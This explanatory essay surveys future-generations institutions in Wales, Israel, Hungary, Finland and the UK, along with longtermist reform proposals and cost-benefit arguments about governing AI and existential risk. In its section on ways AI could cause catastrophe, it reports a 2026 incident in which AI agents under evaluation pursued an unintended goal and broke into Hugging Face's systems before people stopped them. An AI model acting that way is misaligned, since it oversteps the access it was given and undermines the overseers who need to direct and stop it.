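# Using institutions for future generations to govern AI and existential risk

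## What future-generations institutions are and how existential risk came into the discussion

A future-generations institution is a public body meant to bring the interests of people not yet born into present decisions. Democracies began setting up such bodies in the early 1990s, mostly with the environment and sustainable development in mind. Since about 2017, researchers and campaigners who worry about human extinction have tried to get these bodies, or new ones like them, to cover pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and other dangers on that scale.

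Political scientists call the problem behind these institutions short-termism. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a study for the International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance, traces it partly to terms of office of three to five years, which reward politicians for quick gains. The other cause is that people who do not exist yet cannot vote or complain. A government that puts off reforming pensions or cutting emissions avoids trouble now and leaves the consequences to a later government. Institutions for future generations are meant to remedy this by giving someone the job of objecting to such delays.

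Representing future generations is difficult because nobody can ask them what they want, and they will presumably disagree among themselves. Rose (2024) points out in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations* that scholars have not settled whether anyone can represent them at all. Office-holders have found ways to work despite this. Israel's former commissioner, for instance, tried to keep the widest range of choices open to later generations instead of guessing at their wishes.

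### Three kinds of body

A guardian or commissioner is an independent office-holder who advises, reviews or speaks publicly on behalf of future generations. Wales has had one since 2016. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created one of the strongest in 2001 and gave the post to a former judge, Shlomo Shoham. He received every draft law that was not confidential, could present an evaluation to the committee handling it, and decided how long the evaluation would take. He could therefore delay bills, which mattered a good deal when a bill affected the budget and time was short. In *Democratic Governance for the Future*, a set of case studies for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, Rose and Hoffmann (2026) count 93 successes among the office's 166 legislative initiatives, achieved with a staff of no more than four. They also describe Shoham using his power to delay carefully, because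 a simple majority of the Knesset could change the law behind the office. The post nevertheless stayed empty after his five-year term and was formally abolished in 2010.

A parliamentary committee for the future consists of sitting members of parliament, who serve on it alongside their ordinary duties. Finland's, which dates from 1993, is the usual model. Germany's version is the Parliamentary Advisory Council on Sustainable Development, whose members come from the party groups in the Bundestag. It checks whether the government has properly assessed how its draft laws would affect sustainability.

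Foresight units are closer to the civil service. Their staff study possible futures and report on them to a government or parliament, usually without claiming to speak for anybody. In Finland, the Prime Minister's Office coordinates this work across the ministries. The current government's scenarios, one of which is titled "A World of Tech Giants", run to 2045.

Many countries also have a sustainable development council, in which employers, unions, environmental groups and others jointly issue recommendations. These councils are the most common type of body in Rose's survey, making up ten of the 25, although few have "future" in their titles.

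### Founding texts written for the environment

Rose searched the world's liberal democracies for bodies that have regular access to government or parliament and speak for future generations across policy areas, and listed 25, nine of which have since closed. The first four date from 1993, the year after the Rio de Janeiro summit on sustainable development. Sixteen of the 25 names contain the summit's term "sustainable development", while six contain "future generations". If anything, the list understates how much such bodies focus on the environment, because Rose left out those that deal with a single area such as climate policy.

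The Welsh law is a good example of the founding texts. *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026), a briefing for the Welsh Parliament, explains that the Act rests on a "sustainable development principle", which requires public bodies to try to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The definition goes back to the Brundtland Commission of 1987. Malta also adopted it in its 2012 Sustainable Development Act, which created the country's Guardian of Future Generations.

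Read literally, the principle covers any catastrophe, including one that AI causes, because people who have died or lost their freedom cannot meet their needs. The rest of the legislation narrows it. The Welsh Act turns the principle into goals for social, economic, environmental and cultural well-being, and into duties for bodies such as health boards and fire authorities. In Hungary, campaigners wanted an ombudsman for justice between generations in general, but they accepted one for the environment to win enough votes in parliament. The office opened with that remit in 2008.

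Israel is the exception. The Knesset's law listed science and technology among the commissioner's subjects, along with the environment, health and the economy, and a Knesset document gave genetic engineering as an example of what the commissioner might examine. So more than twenty years ago, at least one legislature wrote a mandate broad enough to cover AI, although it excluded foreign and security policy.

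### Existential risk and advanced AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second half of the definition covers outcomes in which people survive but never recover, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss of life or value worldwide. Writers often set the threshold at 10% of the population, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. Covid-19 killed far fewer people. Humanity might well recover from a disaster of that size, so a global catastrophic risk need not be existential. *Future Proof*, a risk-management plan for the UK, uses "extreme risk" for both.

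People who study existential risk became interested in future-generations institutions largely through longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. On this view, extinction is the worst way to fail later generations, so an office that exists to protect them seems a natural place to work on preventing it. *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021), an essay collection from the philanthropic advisory group Longview Philanthropy, brings the two subjects together, with chapters on reforming parliaments and on a British future generations bill alongside others on pandemics, extreme climate change and AI safety.

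Concern about AI has since spread well beyond longtermists. In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, warned that the gap between rapidly improving capabilities and effective ways of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel described catastrophe as a possibility, not a forecast, and did not use the word "extinction". Still, the text reflects a broad consensus among the panel's members, who come from every region of the world, including the United States and China.

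AI could cause a catastrophe in roughly four ways. The most familiar is misuse, where a person or group uses a capable system for harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

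An accident can happen without anyone intending harm, when a system that people rely on gives a wrong answer or takes a wrong action. Most such failures would be local. To cause a global catastrophe, a failure would probably have to occur in many places at once or in something like a weapons system.

Loss of control is the possibility that most sets AI apart from other technologies. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's announcement of a brief on an incident that summer, defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. In the incident, AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the developer OpenAI was evaluating them. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's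 co-chair, said that three conditions for loss of control had come together outside a laboratory: a goal the agents' makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. People stopped the agents. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not accept the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

Finally, a company, a government or a small faction could use AI to gain power over everyone else. The panel's July report warned that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could allow authoritarian capture. If the resulting regime became permanent, it would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

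### How AI differs from climate change as a policy problem

Climate change is the problem future-generations institutions know best, and Averchenkova and colleagues treat it as the model case of a long-term challenge. AI differs from climate change in at least three ways that matter to a commissioner or committee.

One is speed. Greenhouse gases build up over decades, and no single year's emissions settle the outcome, so a commissioner who publishes a major report every five years can still be in time to change a transport plan or a building standard. AI leaves much less time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace held, the tasks would become three to eight times as long between one annual report and the next.

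The two problems also differ in who controls their sources. Emissions come from millions of sources, and public authorities run, license or plan many of them, such as roads, housing, power stations and hospitals. A body that can influence public authorities therefore has some influence over emissions. The most capable AI models, by contrast, come from a handful of private developers, and companies in the United States and China build almost all of them. By the panel's figures, the two countries have 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. Rose found that the United States has never had a national institution for future generations, and the search excluded China, which is not a liberal democracy. Most of the institutions are therefore outside the countries where the leading developers are based.

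Until the Orbán government took away the office's independence in 2011, Hungary's ombudsman for future generations could demand confidential information from private businesses and enter sites where irreversible environmental damage was imminent. A legislature could give a similar institution such rights over AI companies. These rights would help only where the companies have something to inspect within the country's jurisdiction.

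The third difference is that the evidence on AI is less settled. Scientists agree on why the planet is warming and on what would slow it, so a commissioner who criticises a new motorway can start from accepted findings. With AI, even the direction of the next few years is in dispute. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. They call the result an evidence dilemma, because rules that come too early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says more bluntly in its *Preliminary Report* that clear evidence may arrive only when it is too late to act on it.

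Climate is a hard case too. Governments have had the science for decades, and emissions are still rising. Short-termism holds governments back, and an institution that has struggled against it on climate will face it again on AI.

If AI caused a catastrophe within the next ten or twenty years, most of the victims would be people who are alive and can vote today. Protecting them is already the job of ministries and security services, and the fact that future generations cannot vote does not explain why governments might neglect it. Ignorance, commercial pressure and rivalry between states seem at least as likely to be the cause. A guardian for future generations might still be useful, but the case for one has to rest on what it could add to those ministries and services.

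### Four questions for any such institution

Whether a particular institution could do anything about AI depends on whether its mandate covers AI, who on its staff understands the technology, what it can compel others to do, and how quickly it can act.

The older bodies show why each of these matters separately. Israel's commissioner had a mandate that covered new technology, but no more than four staff to handle it along with everything from drinking water to pensions. Hungary's ombudsman had 35 staff. Most were lawyers, and the others included two biologists, two economists, an engineer, a physician and a climate expert. That team was well suited to pollution cases but would have had trouble judging whether a company's safety tests were adequate.

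Rose checked whether each body had any means of stopping a government from simply ignoring its advice, such as a right to go to court, a power to delay legislation, or a rule that ministers must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation. Only four of the 25 bodies had at least one. Almost all the others could advise, recommend and publicise. A ministry may heed advice because it has to work with the adviser again next year, but a private AI developer in another country has less reason to listen.

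How quickly an institution acts depends on what prompts it to act as well as on how fast its staff work. Shoham could respond to a bill while the Knesset was still debating it, which is about as quick as any of these offices has been. But he was responding to a bill, and a company can release a new AI model without one.

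## The longtermist plan for reforming government

Most future-generations institutions grew out of environmental politics, but longtermists based their designs on an argument about how many people might live in the future. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, a chapter of *The Long View*, John and MacAskill propose research institutes inside government, a permanent citizens' assembly and a duty to publish the long-run effects of new laws. They would eventually like a second chamber of parliament devoted to future generations. They wrote early in the Covid-19 pandemic and do not discuss AI, so one has to judge from each proposal's design whether it would help govern AI.

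### Why governments look only a few years ahead

John and MacAskill trace short-termism to what politicians know, what they want and the rules they work under.

The effects of a policy are harder to predict further into the future, so even a conscientious minister will give a distant benefit less weight than a certain one next year. John and MacAskill accept this discounting as rational and think better research would reduce it. They are more critical of politicians who react to vivid dangers but overlook slow trends, or who repeat whatever worked last time because the past is easier to observe than the future. They suggest that when the new coronavirus appeared, officials may have assumed it would behave like SARS and MERS instead of working from its own transmission and fatality rates.

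Politicians are impatient, put off unpleasant tasks and favour their own friends, families and communities, who are all alive today. Elections and other institutional rules make this worse. Official estimates of what a law will cost usually cover a few years to a decade, so they leave out later costs. Governments also have trouble binding their successors, and a voter who expects the next government to raid a long-term investment fund has little reason to pay into it.

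Part of this diagnosis is disputable, because relying on experience is sometimes good policy. In the 1970s many experts expected oil production to peak by the 1990s, and a government that believed them might have spent heavily on stockpiling oil it didn't need.

The diagnosis also fits AI less well than it fits pensions or emissions. Ministers lack information about AI, but the technology moves fast enough that even a politician concerned only with the next election would have reason to pay attention to it.

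### Research institutes and a futures assembly

The research institutes would publish regular reports on long-term trends, summarise existing research for legislators, analyse the expected effects of policies and point out problems that politicians neglect because of the electoral calendar. John and MacAskill suggest that professional associations could select the researchers, so that politicians don't choose their own advisers. The institutes would set their own agenda and could study anything of long-term importance, including AI. At most, they could require the legislature to read and respond to their advice.

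The main precedent is the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies for the US Congress between 1972 and 1995, when Congress closed it. In a 1990 study, 91% of congressional staff considered its reports useful or very useful, and according to one analysis, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. This is decent evidence that technical advisers can inform a legislature, but it doesn't show that they can make it look further ahead. An institute on this model could hire people who understand AI, but John and MacAskill do not propose giving it a right to obtain information from the companies that build AI.

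Because experts have no claim to speak for the public, John and MacAskill propose a futures assembly, a permanent body of 50 to 250 citizens chosen by lot to represent future generations. Members would serve full-time for about two years on a salary like a legislator's. They could summon experts and choose their own subjects, but their advice would not bind the government. Since they would not stand for election, they would have no campaigns to fund or parties to please, and experiments suggest that deliberating in such groups reduces partisan hostility. John and MacAskill expect the assembly's recommendations to carry almost as much authority as a consensus of the whole population, so that ignoring them would damage a government's reputation.

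Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, a 100-member body that began work in 2016, led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion. It also shaped the country's Climate Action Plan. But its members answered questions about what living people wanted, and there is much less evidence that citizens will represent someone else. In a Japanese study, parents asked to vote on behalf of their children chose a different party than they chose for themselves in a sizable minority of cases. People may be less conscientious when they represent strangers in the 22nd century.

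### Impact statements and a house for the future

The posterity impact statement is John and MacAskill's version of a future generations impact assessment. They would require one for every proposed law with significant effects beyond the usual policy window of two to four years. It is modelled on the environmental impact assessment, in which a developer or public authority must predict the harm a project will do and commit to a plan for reducing it. The UK's Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, which they cite as a precedent, would have public bodies look at least 25 years ahead. John and MacAskill would set no time limit, and they would not allow a harm to be given less weight merely because it comes later.

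A statement could work just by embarrassing legislators, since the opposition would read it too. John and MacAskill also consider a stricter version, in which legislators who propose a risky law must pay an insurance premium against the expected damage. The law's expected benefits to later generations could offset the premium.

Such statements would cover some decisions that matter for AI, such as a law that subsidises data centres or repeals a safety rule, but not the release of a new model.

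John and MacAskill would give real power to the second chamber, a house for future generations. Either house could propose a law, but both would have to pass it. A constitution would protect the basic rights of present and future people against both houses. The state would choose the new house's members by lot from eligible voters, perhaps with some seats for experts, also chosen by lot within each field. The house and an independent research body would set measurable long-term targets, and the house's members could justify their decisions only by reference to those targets.

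This house could block a bill that weakened AI regulation, or start one that strengthened it. But John and MacAskill describe the house as a goal for the coming decades and centuries. They note that Israel's commissioner and Hungary's ombudsman, which had unusually strong powers, did not last, and conclude that modest bodies have to come first. They may be right about the politics, but a body with enough power could then come too late to influence the important decisions about AI.

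### Paying people for being right

Some decades after members of the future generations house had served, the state would adjust their pensions according to whether the house had met its targets, or how the house sitting at that later time judged its predecessors. John and MacAskill suggest an upper age limit for members, so that most would live long enough to receive the adjusted pensions.

In *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, a version of a chapter in the 2025 collection *Essays on Longtermism*, John applies the idea to a larger futures assembly of 100 to 600 members, who would serve single terms of three to five years. They would spend about the first year learning the job and judging an assembly that sat some thirty years earlier. If the members in 2030 know that the assembly of 2060 will decide their bonus, they have a reason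 to care about 2060. The members in 2060 will want a good mark from the assembly of 2090, which will consider, among other things, how fairly they judged the assembly of 2030. The members in 2030 therefore have to think about 2090 too, and the chain can continue for as long as the institution survives.

The economist Charlotte Siegmann worked out when the chain would hold. Let γ be the satisfaction that members get from awarding a dollar to their predecessors, as a fraction of the value they place on receiving a dollar themselves. Let δ be the discount they apply to a bonus thirty years away, because they are impatient, may die first or expect a later government to abolish the scheme. The condition is

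γ < 1 − δ.

Suppose a dollar to be paid in thirty years is worth 20 cents to a member today, so δ is 0.8. The scheme then works only if giving a dollar away is worth less than 20 cents to that member. Otherwise members would rather be generous to undeserving predecessors than protect their future bonus, and the rewards needed to keep them honest would grow with every generation.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee good decisions. Successive assemblies could also each pay their predecessor in full, whatever it had done. John thinks this is unlikely because most people follow the stated purpose of their office and a parliament would abolish an obviously corrupt assembly. Nobody has tried such a scheme, and John expects that, at best, it would make members consider the next hundred to thousand years.

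This kind of reward is hard to apply to existential risk. If humanity dies out, nobody is left to withhold the bonus, and members already have strong reasons to avoid extinction. If a catastrophe had a 2% chance of happening and did not happen, an assembly that ignored the danger may look as wise thirty years later as one that worked hard to reduce it. The auditors could instead judge members by what they knew at the time, an option John leaves open. They would then have to reconstruct how dangerous AI seemed thirty years earlier, and John would have independent archivists keep the records they need.

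### Wide duties and focused agencies

Critics of the plan distinguish between wide duties and focused agencies, a distinction that cuts across the four proposals. A wide duty, such as the posterity impact statement, requires every department to check its plans and to stop or change any that fail the test. A focused agency has one job, such as tracking asteroids or developing vaccines, and a head whom ministers can replace if the work is bad. The Office of Technology Assessment was a focused agency, and the National Extreme Risks Institute that *Future Proof* proposes would be another.

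The critics' main evidence against wide duties is the US National Environmental Policy Act, which lets opponents of a project go to court over its environmental impact statement. One reader of *Paper summary* (Harris 2023), a digest of John and MacAskill's chapter for the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, commented that the Act now harms the environment by delaying clean infrastructure, and feared that posterity impact statements would also backfire. The danger is arguably greater with posterity statements because nobody can check a forecast for the year 2200, whereas an inspector can check within a few years whether a road polluted a river. An opponent of almost any law could find some long-run harm missing from its statement. Having an independent institute write the statements would help, since its staff would have less reason to use them to obstruct laws.

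Wide duties can work well when they are specific. A rule that new buildings must have smoke alarms is easy to follow and to check, and it saves lives. But somebody had to develop a cheap and reliable alarm first. Similarly, a focused body would have to work out how to test an AI model for dangerous capabilities before a legislature could sensibly require every developer to run the test.

A duty on government departments also falls on the wrong organisations, because departments do not build frontier AI. A focused agency could concentrate on the few companies that do, but it might start to favour them. The same reader warned that agencies often start out useful and later serve an interest group or become one. An AI agency would be exposed to this risk because it would have to recruit from a small pool of specialists whom the companies also want to hire.

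### From longtermism to institutions

John and MacAskill's designs could appeal to people who have never heard of longtermism. Their own reason for them is longtermist, though, and it depends on a chain of claims. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, a working paper that later became another chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, lay out much of the reasoning. In full, it runs roughly like this:

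1. People in the far future matter morally as much as people alive today.
2. There could be a very large number of them.
3. People today can predictably affect how well those lives go, or whether they happen at all.
4. Governments have more influence over the long term than anyone else, and they neglect it.
5. Values such as justice and democracy do not rule out using government for this purpose.
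6. The proposed institutions would make governments do better.

According to Barrett and Schmidt, most philosophers deny that well-being counts for less merely because it comes later. Philosophers disagree more about people who might never exist. Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report*, written for charity donors, says that a generation that let civilisation end would rob trillions of future people of happy lives. Philosophers with a "person-affecting" view reply that bringing somebody into existence is neither good nor bad in itself, and that people who never exist have lost nothing.

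This dispute matters for anyone who wants a guardian to work on preventing extinction. Barrett and Schmidt find it hard to see whom we would have treated unjustly if nobody came to exist. A guardian whose mandate rests on justice to future people can object to buried nuclear waste on their behalf, but it is less clear that it can object to extinction.

The number of future people is less of a problem for the argument. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which would leave humans some 700,000, and the Earth could support human life for at least 500 million years. Barrett and Schmidt cite a conservative estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, or about 10,000 for everyone alive today. Estimates that include space settlement and digital minds go as high as 10⁴⁵. The argument holds even if one dismisses the larger figures as speculation, because the next few centuries alone will probably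 contain many more people than are alive now.

The long-term effects of most policies are hard to predict. Nobody knows, for example, what a change in tax law will do to people in a thousand years. Extinction is the main exception, because its effects would last without any further cause, and this is why longtermists give it so much attention. But person-affecting philosophers deny that future people lose anything through extinction, because those people would never exist. Neither problem applies to a permanent tyranny, since its effects would last and there would be people living under it.

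Barrett and Schmidt think the argument is stronger for governments than for individuals. A donor who gives to AI safety may have only a minuscule chance of making a difference, and many people doubt that such tiny chances should guide anyone's actions, however much is at stake. A state has much better odds. It can also spread the cost, and citizens already expect it to be impartial in ways they would not expect of a parent. Institutions often last, too, as the US Constitution has. But Barrett and Schmidt concede that an individual who tries to reform a government may again have poor odds. Institutions for future generations also may not last, as the closures on Rose's list show.

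Longtermists can argue that when enough lives are at stake, consequences outweigh values such as justice and democracy, much as governments take exceptional measures in a war. Barrett and Schmidt treat this argument with caution. Many theories hold that a government is legitimate only if its citizens consent to its rule or if it acts on the outcome of a fair vote, and most citizens have never agreed to longtermist policies. A government that declared a permanent emergency on behalf of the future would also risk the lasting tyranny that longtermists fear. These objections are serious for a chamber that can veto laws, but have little force against a body that only gives advice.

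The last claim, that the institutions would work, has the least evidence. The precedents show that research offices and citizens' assemblies have influenced decisions, mostly on questions that affected people living at the time. Nobody has shown that any of them made a government give more weight to the distant future.

### The cost-benefit challenge

Longtermists have questioned whether governments should act on this argument. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley make two objections to using it in politics. First, many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Second, voters would remove a government that acted on the premise, because it would have to go much further than they want. Such a government could justify cutting pensions, medical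 care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk, or building underground colonies whose residents would live cut off from everyone else.

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments do not need the longtermist premise to justify preventing global catastrophes. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than the usual 10% of the population. Their risk estimates for the next hundred years come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts existential risk at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. They then apply the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies use for road safety and pollution.

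The method requires putting a dollar value on reducing the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their own risk by one in 10,000, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and Shulman and Thornley use the bottom of its range, about $7 million. They discount benefits by 7% a year, the highest rate in the official guidance, and assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years.

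| Step | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a global catastrophe in 100 years | 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) | about 17% |
| Risk in one decade, at a constant rate | 1 − 0.83^(1/10) | about 1.85% |
| An American's risk of dying in one this decade | 1.85% × 5/9, minus deaths from other causes | about 1% |
| Assumed effect of the spending on the decade's risk | | 0.1 percentage points less |
| American lives saved on average | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
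| Value at $7 million each | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans alive today | about 80% | $517 billion |
| Cost of the programme | | under $400 billion |

The fraction is 5/9 because a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people out of a population of fewer than 9 billion. On these figures, the programme is worth its cost even if future generations and foreigners are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley find that the benefits are more than 20 times the costs under assumptions they consider more realistic (a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate).

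The result depends mostly on the assumption that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support this figure with a thought experiment rather than a derivation. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the current evidence, and to accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. If only living Americans are counted, the programme breaks even at a little under 0.08 points, so the conservative version doesn't have much margin for error. The result also depends on the value placed on a life. If the government valued a year of healthy life at $100,000, which is closer to the figures used in health policy, the benefit to all Americans would be about $412 billion, barely enough to cover the cost.

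Pandemic defences account for most of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, and AI safety and governance for up to $10 billion. On their conservative figures, $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by about 0.002 percentage points, or one in 50,000. That seems a modest requirement, provided the money buys research or regulation that works. But the evidence for spending on AI is weaker than for pandemics. Shulman and Thornley can justify the pandemic spending from the cost of Covid-19 alone, which one estimate puts at $16 trillion for the United States, but they have no such precedent for AI and have to rely on forecasts.

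Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI with a different model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). He calculates that the average person should be willing to pay about $100,000, more than a year's income per head, to avoid a 1% risk of death. In most of the scenarios he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight. One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion, compared with about $40 billion a year for Shulman and Thornley's whole programme. The result depends on how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

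Shulman and Thornley expect a government that followed cost-benefit analysis to remove almost as much existential risk as a longtermist one, because the best measures would pass a cost-benefit test anyway and each further measure removes less risk. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research might halve the first chance, and better detection might halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other would remove only a quarter of a point. The numbers are invented, and Shulman and Thornley do not show that measures against AI risk reduce each other's effect to the same degree.

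### What a guardian adds

Barrett and Schmidt welcome the overlap between protecting living people and protecting future people, because it suggests that reducing existential risk need not compete with justice for people alive now. But the overlap may also make a guardian for future people seem unnecessary. If the safety of living people is reason enough to act, a ministry could do the same work in the name of today's voters and avoid an argument about people who may never exist.

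Ministries have not done this, however. Shulman and Thornley explain that everyone benefits from a safer world but hardly anyone is rewarded for working towards it, and that politicians gain little by preventing a disaster voters have never seen. They hope that longtermists will volunteer to put the subject on the agenda. A public office could do this as its job, with regular access to ministers and draft laws. But this argument supports an office for catastrophic risk, whose mandate need not mention future generations.

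A guardian of future people has more to add where cost-benefit analysis gives their interests little weight, and discounting is the clearest example. At a discount rate of 7% a year, saving a life valued at $7 million a century from now counts for about $8,000 today. Even at 2%, it counts for less than $1 million. An agency that follows the official method will therefore give very little weight to a policy's dangers if they appear after 2100.

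Some protections also do little for people alive now. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. It would save too few people to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, so they would fund it only to the extent that citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. They point out that $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. That willingness depends on whether anyone has raised the subject. In one survey they cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share was 50% among people asked to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% among those asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. A guardian with a public platform could raise such questions regularly.

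The best case for a guardian is the danger that a regime could use AI to rule permanently. Shulman and Thornley's calculation counts deaths, so such a regime would barely affect the result if it killed few people. Economists could ask citizens what they would pay to avoid it, but they have no standard figure for political freedom as they do for a life, and discounting would again shrink the loss to later generations. Barrett and Schmidt take the danger seriously, and mention that AI surveillance could help a dictatorship last and that a very powerful AI system could fix in place whatever goals its makers gave it.

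A guardian for future generations could work on AI and existential risk without relying on longtermism. Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, argues that living citizens should act as trustees of democracy and make sure that future citizens keep competent control over their collective decisions. Trustees need not guess what those citizens will want, or believe that it would be a tragedy if they never existed. A guardian who applied this view to AI would ask whether a decision could be reversed later, and whether it would give a company or a government power that nobody could take back.

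Present and future people may still disagree about how fast to develop technology. Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people alive today of new cures for disease, and a guardian might well recommend more caution than those people want. A guardian whose only power was to publish its reasons and try to persuade them would be doing what Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to do. Their objection is much stronger against John and MacAskill's second chamber, which could overrule the house that living voters elected.

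## The UK parliamentary group and the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill

In Britain, people worried about existential risk began with the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which started in 2017 and was much more modest than the bodies John and MacAskill propose. An all-party parliamentary group is an informal association of MPs and members of the House of Lords who share an interest. It has no legal powers and no public budget, and people from outside Parliament often run it.

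The parliamentary group grew out of a paper by Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, who had links to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, published in the journal *Futures* in 2018, treats catastrophic risks from new technology as a question of justice between generations. It compares institutions in Singapore, Finland, Hungary, Israel, Scotland and Wales, and examines why some succeeded while others closed. The options included foresight work inside government, as in Singapore; a parliamentary committee, as in Finland; and independent offices, as in Wales, Israel and Hungary. An all-party group was weaker than any of these, but parliamentarians could form one without a new law or the government's permission.

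Sam Hilton, who had worked in the civil service and in effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, ran the group's secretariat from 2019 to early 2021. Hilton, writing as weeatquince (2025) in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, reports starting with about £30,000 and the equivalent of one full-time employee. Membership rose from 23 parliamentarians in March 2019 to 100 in January 2021, about one in fourteen members of the two Houses. In that time the group wrote a report on risk management, helped bring about a House of Lords committee on risk planning, and began campaigning for a future generations law.

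No founding law fixed the group's subjects, and nothing obliged it to keep AI or any other risk on its agenda, so its work depended on its members and staff. Under Hilton it worked on long-term decision-making, national risk management and pandemics. A colleague with a background in defence took over in 2022, and the group turned to scenario planning and the future of Ukraine. Hilton suspects that donors from effective altruism may for a time have funded work that did not match their interests.

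### What Lord Bird's Bill would have required

A law could have provided that obligation. Lord Bird, founder of the *Big Issue* magazine, introduced the *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* in the House of Lords in May 2021. It was a private member's bill, proposed by an individual member rather than the government. Bird told the Lords that he had stolen it from Wales and made it "slightly different", according to the debate transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* (2021).

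In *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill Explanatory Notes*, Bird (2021) gives existential risk as one reason for the Bill, saying that a new report on long-term risks would improve the country's preparedness for it. However, courts give such notes little weight, and the term does not appear in the Bill's clauses. The Bill's central duty is sustainable development, which every public body would have to carry out by setting and meeting "wellbeing objectives". These objectives would serve national goals set by a minister after a public consultation.

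The bill's most important provision for extreme risks was the futures and forecasting report. Within a year of each general election, a minister would have to publish an assessment of risks over at least the next 25 years. The report would have to cover "high-impact, low-probability risks", risks that might emerge or grow, and each department's plans to prevent and prepare for them. At the time, the National Risk Register, the public version of the government's classified risk assessment, covered only the next two years. That is long enough for floods and strikes but too short to capture most of what a new technology might do.

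An advanced AI system would clearly have qualified as a risk that might emerge or grow, but the reporting timetable would have been a problem. If the law had been in force at the December 2019 election, the first report would have been due by the end of 2020 and the next by July 2025. ChatGPT came out between those dates, in November 2022. Ministers could have published something in the interim, but the Bill would not have required it. The Bill also required the report to take into account advice from three expert bodies, the UK's Climate Change Committee and the UN-backed panels on climate and on biodiversity, but it named none for pandemics or technology.

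The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts, would have had to estimate the likelihood of "total economic collapse". Bird's notes recommend "superforecasting" for such estimates and mention a horizon of 25 years or more. That is optimistic, because the method's reputation rests mostly on questions that were settled within about a year.

The bill would have required public bodies to publish a future generations impact assessment for every proposed change in public spending, taxation or policy, or to explain in writing why they saw no need for one. If an assessment found that a change would harm a body's wellbeing objectives, the body would also have had to publish a plan for reducing the harm, but it would not have had to abandon the change.

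A joint committee of six MPs and six peers would have examined any bill it chose and proposed amendments. It could also have held inquiries and helped appoint the Future Generations Commission, the guardian body the Bill would have created. The prime minister would have appointed the commissioners for seven years, subject to the approval of both Houses. In his notes, Bird envisaged an expert from each of the UK's four nations and a young person from each of the three devolved nations. This would have guaranteed members from different places and of different ages, but not that any of them understood AI or biology. The Commission could have hired specialists, but a minister would have had to approve the number of staff and would have set its funding.

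The Commission could review any public body, require it to hand over information, and make recommendations. The body then had to take all reasonable steps to follow them, or publish its reasons for doing something else. If the Commission investigated and found a breach, it could ask the High Court for an order, and the court could also impose a fine. The Commission would have had both a right to go to court and a right to a written answer, while few of the bodies on Rose's list had either.

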